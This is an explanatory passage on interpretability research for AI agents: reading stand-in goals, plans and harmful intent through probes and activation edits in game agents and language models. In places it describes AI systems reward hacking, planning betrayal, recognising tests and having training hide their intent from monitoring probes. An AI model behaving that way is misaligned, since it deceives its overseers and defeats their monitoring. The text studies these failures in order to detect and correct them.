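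McGrath and colleagues also stress that their method measures correlation, not causation. A probe may even detect something that merely accompanies the concept. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) distinguishes the claim that information is present in a network from the claim that the network uses it. Probes mainly support the first claim. To show that the network uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether behaviour changes.

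### When the stand-in comes first

Developmental interpretability is the study of how abilities develop over training. In a recent study directly relevant to stand-in goals, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to find cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the games and could be anywhere in the rest. In the first stage of training, the agent moved up and left with equal probability. In the second, it headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could. It went straight to the cheese only in the third stage.

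The accompanying theory describes an idealised learner that weighs performance against simplicity. Leaving out smaller terms, it favours the policy with the lowest value of

n × regret + λ log n

where n is the amount of experience and λ measures the policy's complexity. Suppose that heading for the corner has a regret of 0.1 and a complexity of 5, while heading for the cheese has a regret of 0 and a complexity of 20. The learner prefers the corner until n reaches about 1,040, and then switches. If games that expose the difference are ten times rarer, so that the regret is 0.01, it switches only at about 14,400.

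In the experiment, regret fell in steps and the estimated complexity rose at the same points, as the theory predicts. When rare revealing levels fail to correct an agent, training may have ended before it switched to a more complex strategy. An agent that always attacks is probably simpler than one that first checks whether apples are scarce, so it might appear earlier.

The complexity estimate is useful to a developer because it doesn't require a named concept. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, it can distinguish two models with the same training loss. But a jump in complexity shows only that the policy has changed, and the developer still has to find out how. So far, the evidence in reinforcement learning comes from a simple grid world.

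### Editing what an agent sees

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an agent trained on CoinRun. They used attribution, which estimates how much each part of the picture raises or lowers one of the network's outputs, to find features in a middle layer that responded to coins, enemies and buzzsaws. To check their interpretation, they edited the network's weights by hand to make the agent ignore one kind of hazard. The table gives the share of 10,000 levels that each version failed because of each hazard.

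| Version | Buzzsaws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original agent, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits had the intended effects and changed little else (enemies can change direction, which may explain the 0.97%). But they were incomplete, since the edited agent avoided buzzsaws much better than the original agent did when buzzsaws were hidden from it. The network must therefore have had other ways of detecting them.

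This kind of edit changes what the agent perceives but not its goal. A racing agent that couldn't see its rivals would no longer push them off the track on purpose, but it would drive into them by accident.

A readable feature does not reveal the agent's goal either. The coin feature raised this agent's estimate of success, but it would be useful whether the agent sought the coin or the end of the level, because in training, seeing the coin meant that the end was near. Agents trained on such levels generally run past a coin that lies somewhere else, which is the standard case of goal misgeneralisation.

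Hilton and colleagues also found that more varied training made the network easier to interpret. Two researchers judged about 20% of the examined features to be interpretable in agents trained on 100 levels, and about 84% in agents trained on 100,000. These judgements were subjective, and Hilton and colleagues call their general hypothesis, that varied training produces interpretable features, "highly unproven". If it holds, an agent trained in a single arena will be hard to inspect as well as likely to fail elsewhere.

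### Two goals in one maze network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the goals of a network from the cheese-and-maze experiments. The agent had trained with the cheese always in the five-by-five-square region at the top-right corner. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances, including the one from the cheese to the split, predicted its choice 82.4% of the time. The agent had apparently learned both goals, and the layout of the maze influenced which one it pursued.

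The researchers looked at a layer of the network with 128 channels, each a grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the map. Eleven of these channels tracked the cheese's location. When the researchers replaced the activations in those eleven with ones from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases. When the replacements came from a maze with the cheese in the same place, it changed in 11%.

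Raising one activation out of 32,768 was often enough to send the agent towards a chosen spot. This worked better near the agent's usual route to the corner than far from it. Moving the actual cheese always worked better than editing the activation, so the eleven channels were only part of the mechanism.

Mini and colleagues recorded how the agent's activations changed when cheese was added to a maze. When they subtracted that difference during play, the agent often ignored the cheese. They built a similar difference for the corner. Adding it drew the agent to the corner more strongly, but subtracting it did not weaken the pull. A developer who wanted to correct this agent would need to remove the corner goal, which is a stand-in, and leave the intended goal of reaching the cheese. The researchers could read both goals, but this method did not let them make that correction.

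### Plans in a box-pushing agent

If an agent forms plans internally, a developer who can read them might detect a slow betrayal before its last step, which a filter on single actions can't do. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) showed that reading plans is possible in at least one game. The agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and can ruin a level with one wrong push. It had no built-in model of the game or planning procedure.

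The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each probe used only the 32 activations for that square in one layer, yet it did far better than a probe of the raw board. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, and in some levels the agent replaced an unworkable route with a longer one.

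To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long route. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to the activations at the start of the long route. Depending on the layer, the agent then walked the longer way in 90% to 99% of cases and pushed a box the longer way in 56% to 81%. When they added random vectors of similar size instead, it walked the longer way in 28% to 34% of cases and pushed a box the longer way in 4% to 32%. The probes had therefore found something that guided the agent's behaviour.

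The researchers also examined 50 checkpoints from early in training. The agent began to benefit reliably from extra time to think only once its plans were readable. A developer could use this as a warning sign, because an agent that plans can learn attacks that take many steps to prepare.

A Sokoban agent has no rival, and its plans are about squares on a small board. To read a plan to betray an ally, researchers would need to know which of an agent's internal features correspond to allies and promises.

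### Signs of harmful intent

Work on internal signs of harm has focused on language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how probes for these models have moved from diagnosis to active monitoring, partly because they need less compute than having another model read all the text. *Telling FIBS* (2026) lists reward hacking in coding tasks among the behaviors probes have detected.

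Probes that do well on familiar data can perform unevenly on new kinds of data, according to *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026). Models may also represent different kinds of deception differently, so a probe trained on bluffs in poker might miss a false promise in Diplomacy. *AgentDecept* (2026) cites critics who warn against treating a probe's score as a direct measure of what a model believes.

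A developer could try to use a probe to control an agent by penalising the agent whenever the probe detects harmful intent. But training may change how the network represents the intent instead of removing it, in which case the probe would no longer detect the intent and the behaviour would remain. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) addresses this problem in language models. One of its designs uses 16 probes on the same layer and counts a harmful response as detected if any of them flags it.

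### How much understanding does steering require?

One view is that developers don't need to inspect the network if they test behaviour thoroughly and get the incentives right, and some evidence supports this. Sony AI made its racing agent acceptable to stewards by adjusting penalties, opponents and the choice of checkpoint, and its account of the work does not rely on examining the network's internals. Researchers greatly improved the CoinRun agents by placing coins at random, which did not require knowing what was happening inside them. Even in the maze study, the researchers discovered the agent's two goals by watching where it went.

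Mini and colleagues argue for the opposing view. They warn that behavioural tests can mislead, because goal misgeneralisation may show only after release.

Developers can expose a wrong goal by testing the agent in a situation where that goal would lead to different behaviour from the intended one. In the apple world, for example, they could make apples plentiful. The disagreement is therefore about whether developers can think of such a situation and stage it. For small games they usually can. This is much harder with an agent that might betray its alliance after three months, or with a language model that might recognise a test.

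Inspection also depends on knowing what to look for. To train a probe to detect planned betrayal, developers need examples of agents planning it, which they get by staging situations in which agents betray others. Mini and colleagues knew to look for the cheese and the corner because earlier tests had exposed the confusion between them. Probes would be most valuable on models with hidden goals, but *Telling FIBS* cites a 2026 test on such a model in which they were ineffective.

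On this evidence, behavioural measurement and good incentives should come first, and inspection is most useful for suggesting what to test next. For example, if inspection suggests that an agent responds to the corner of a maze, researchers can test this by moving the cheese. These priorities could change as inspection methods improve. The networks in the game studies were small (the maze agent had 3.5 million parameters) and had few objects to represent.

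Inspection could be tested directly on aggression without a large network. Researchers could train Gathering agents with scarce apples, probe each checkpoint for a signal that the rival is in the line of fire, and see whether that signal becomes readable before the agents start shooting. They could then edit the signal and count both shots and apples. If the agent stopped shooting but still picked apples and made room for its rival, developers would have a way to control aggression as well as observe it.
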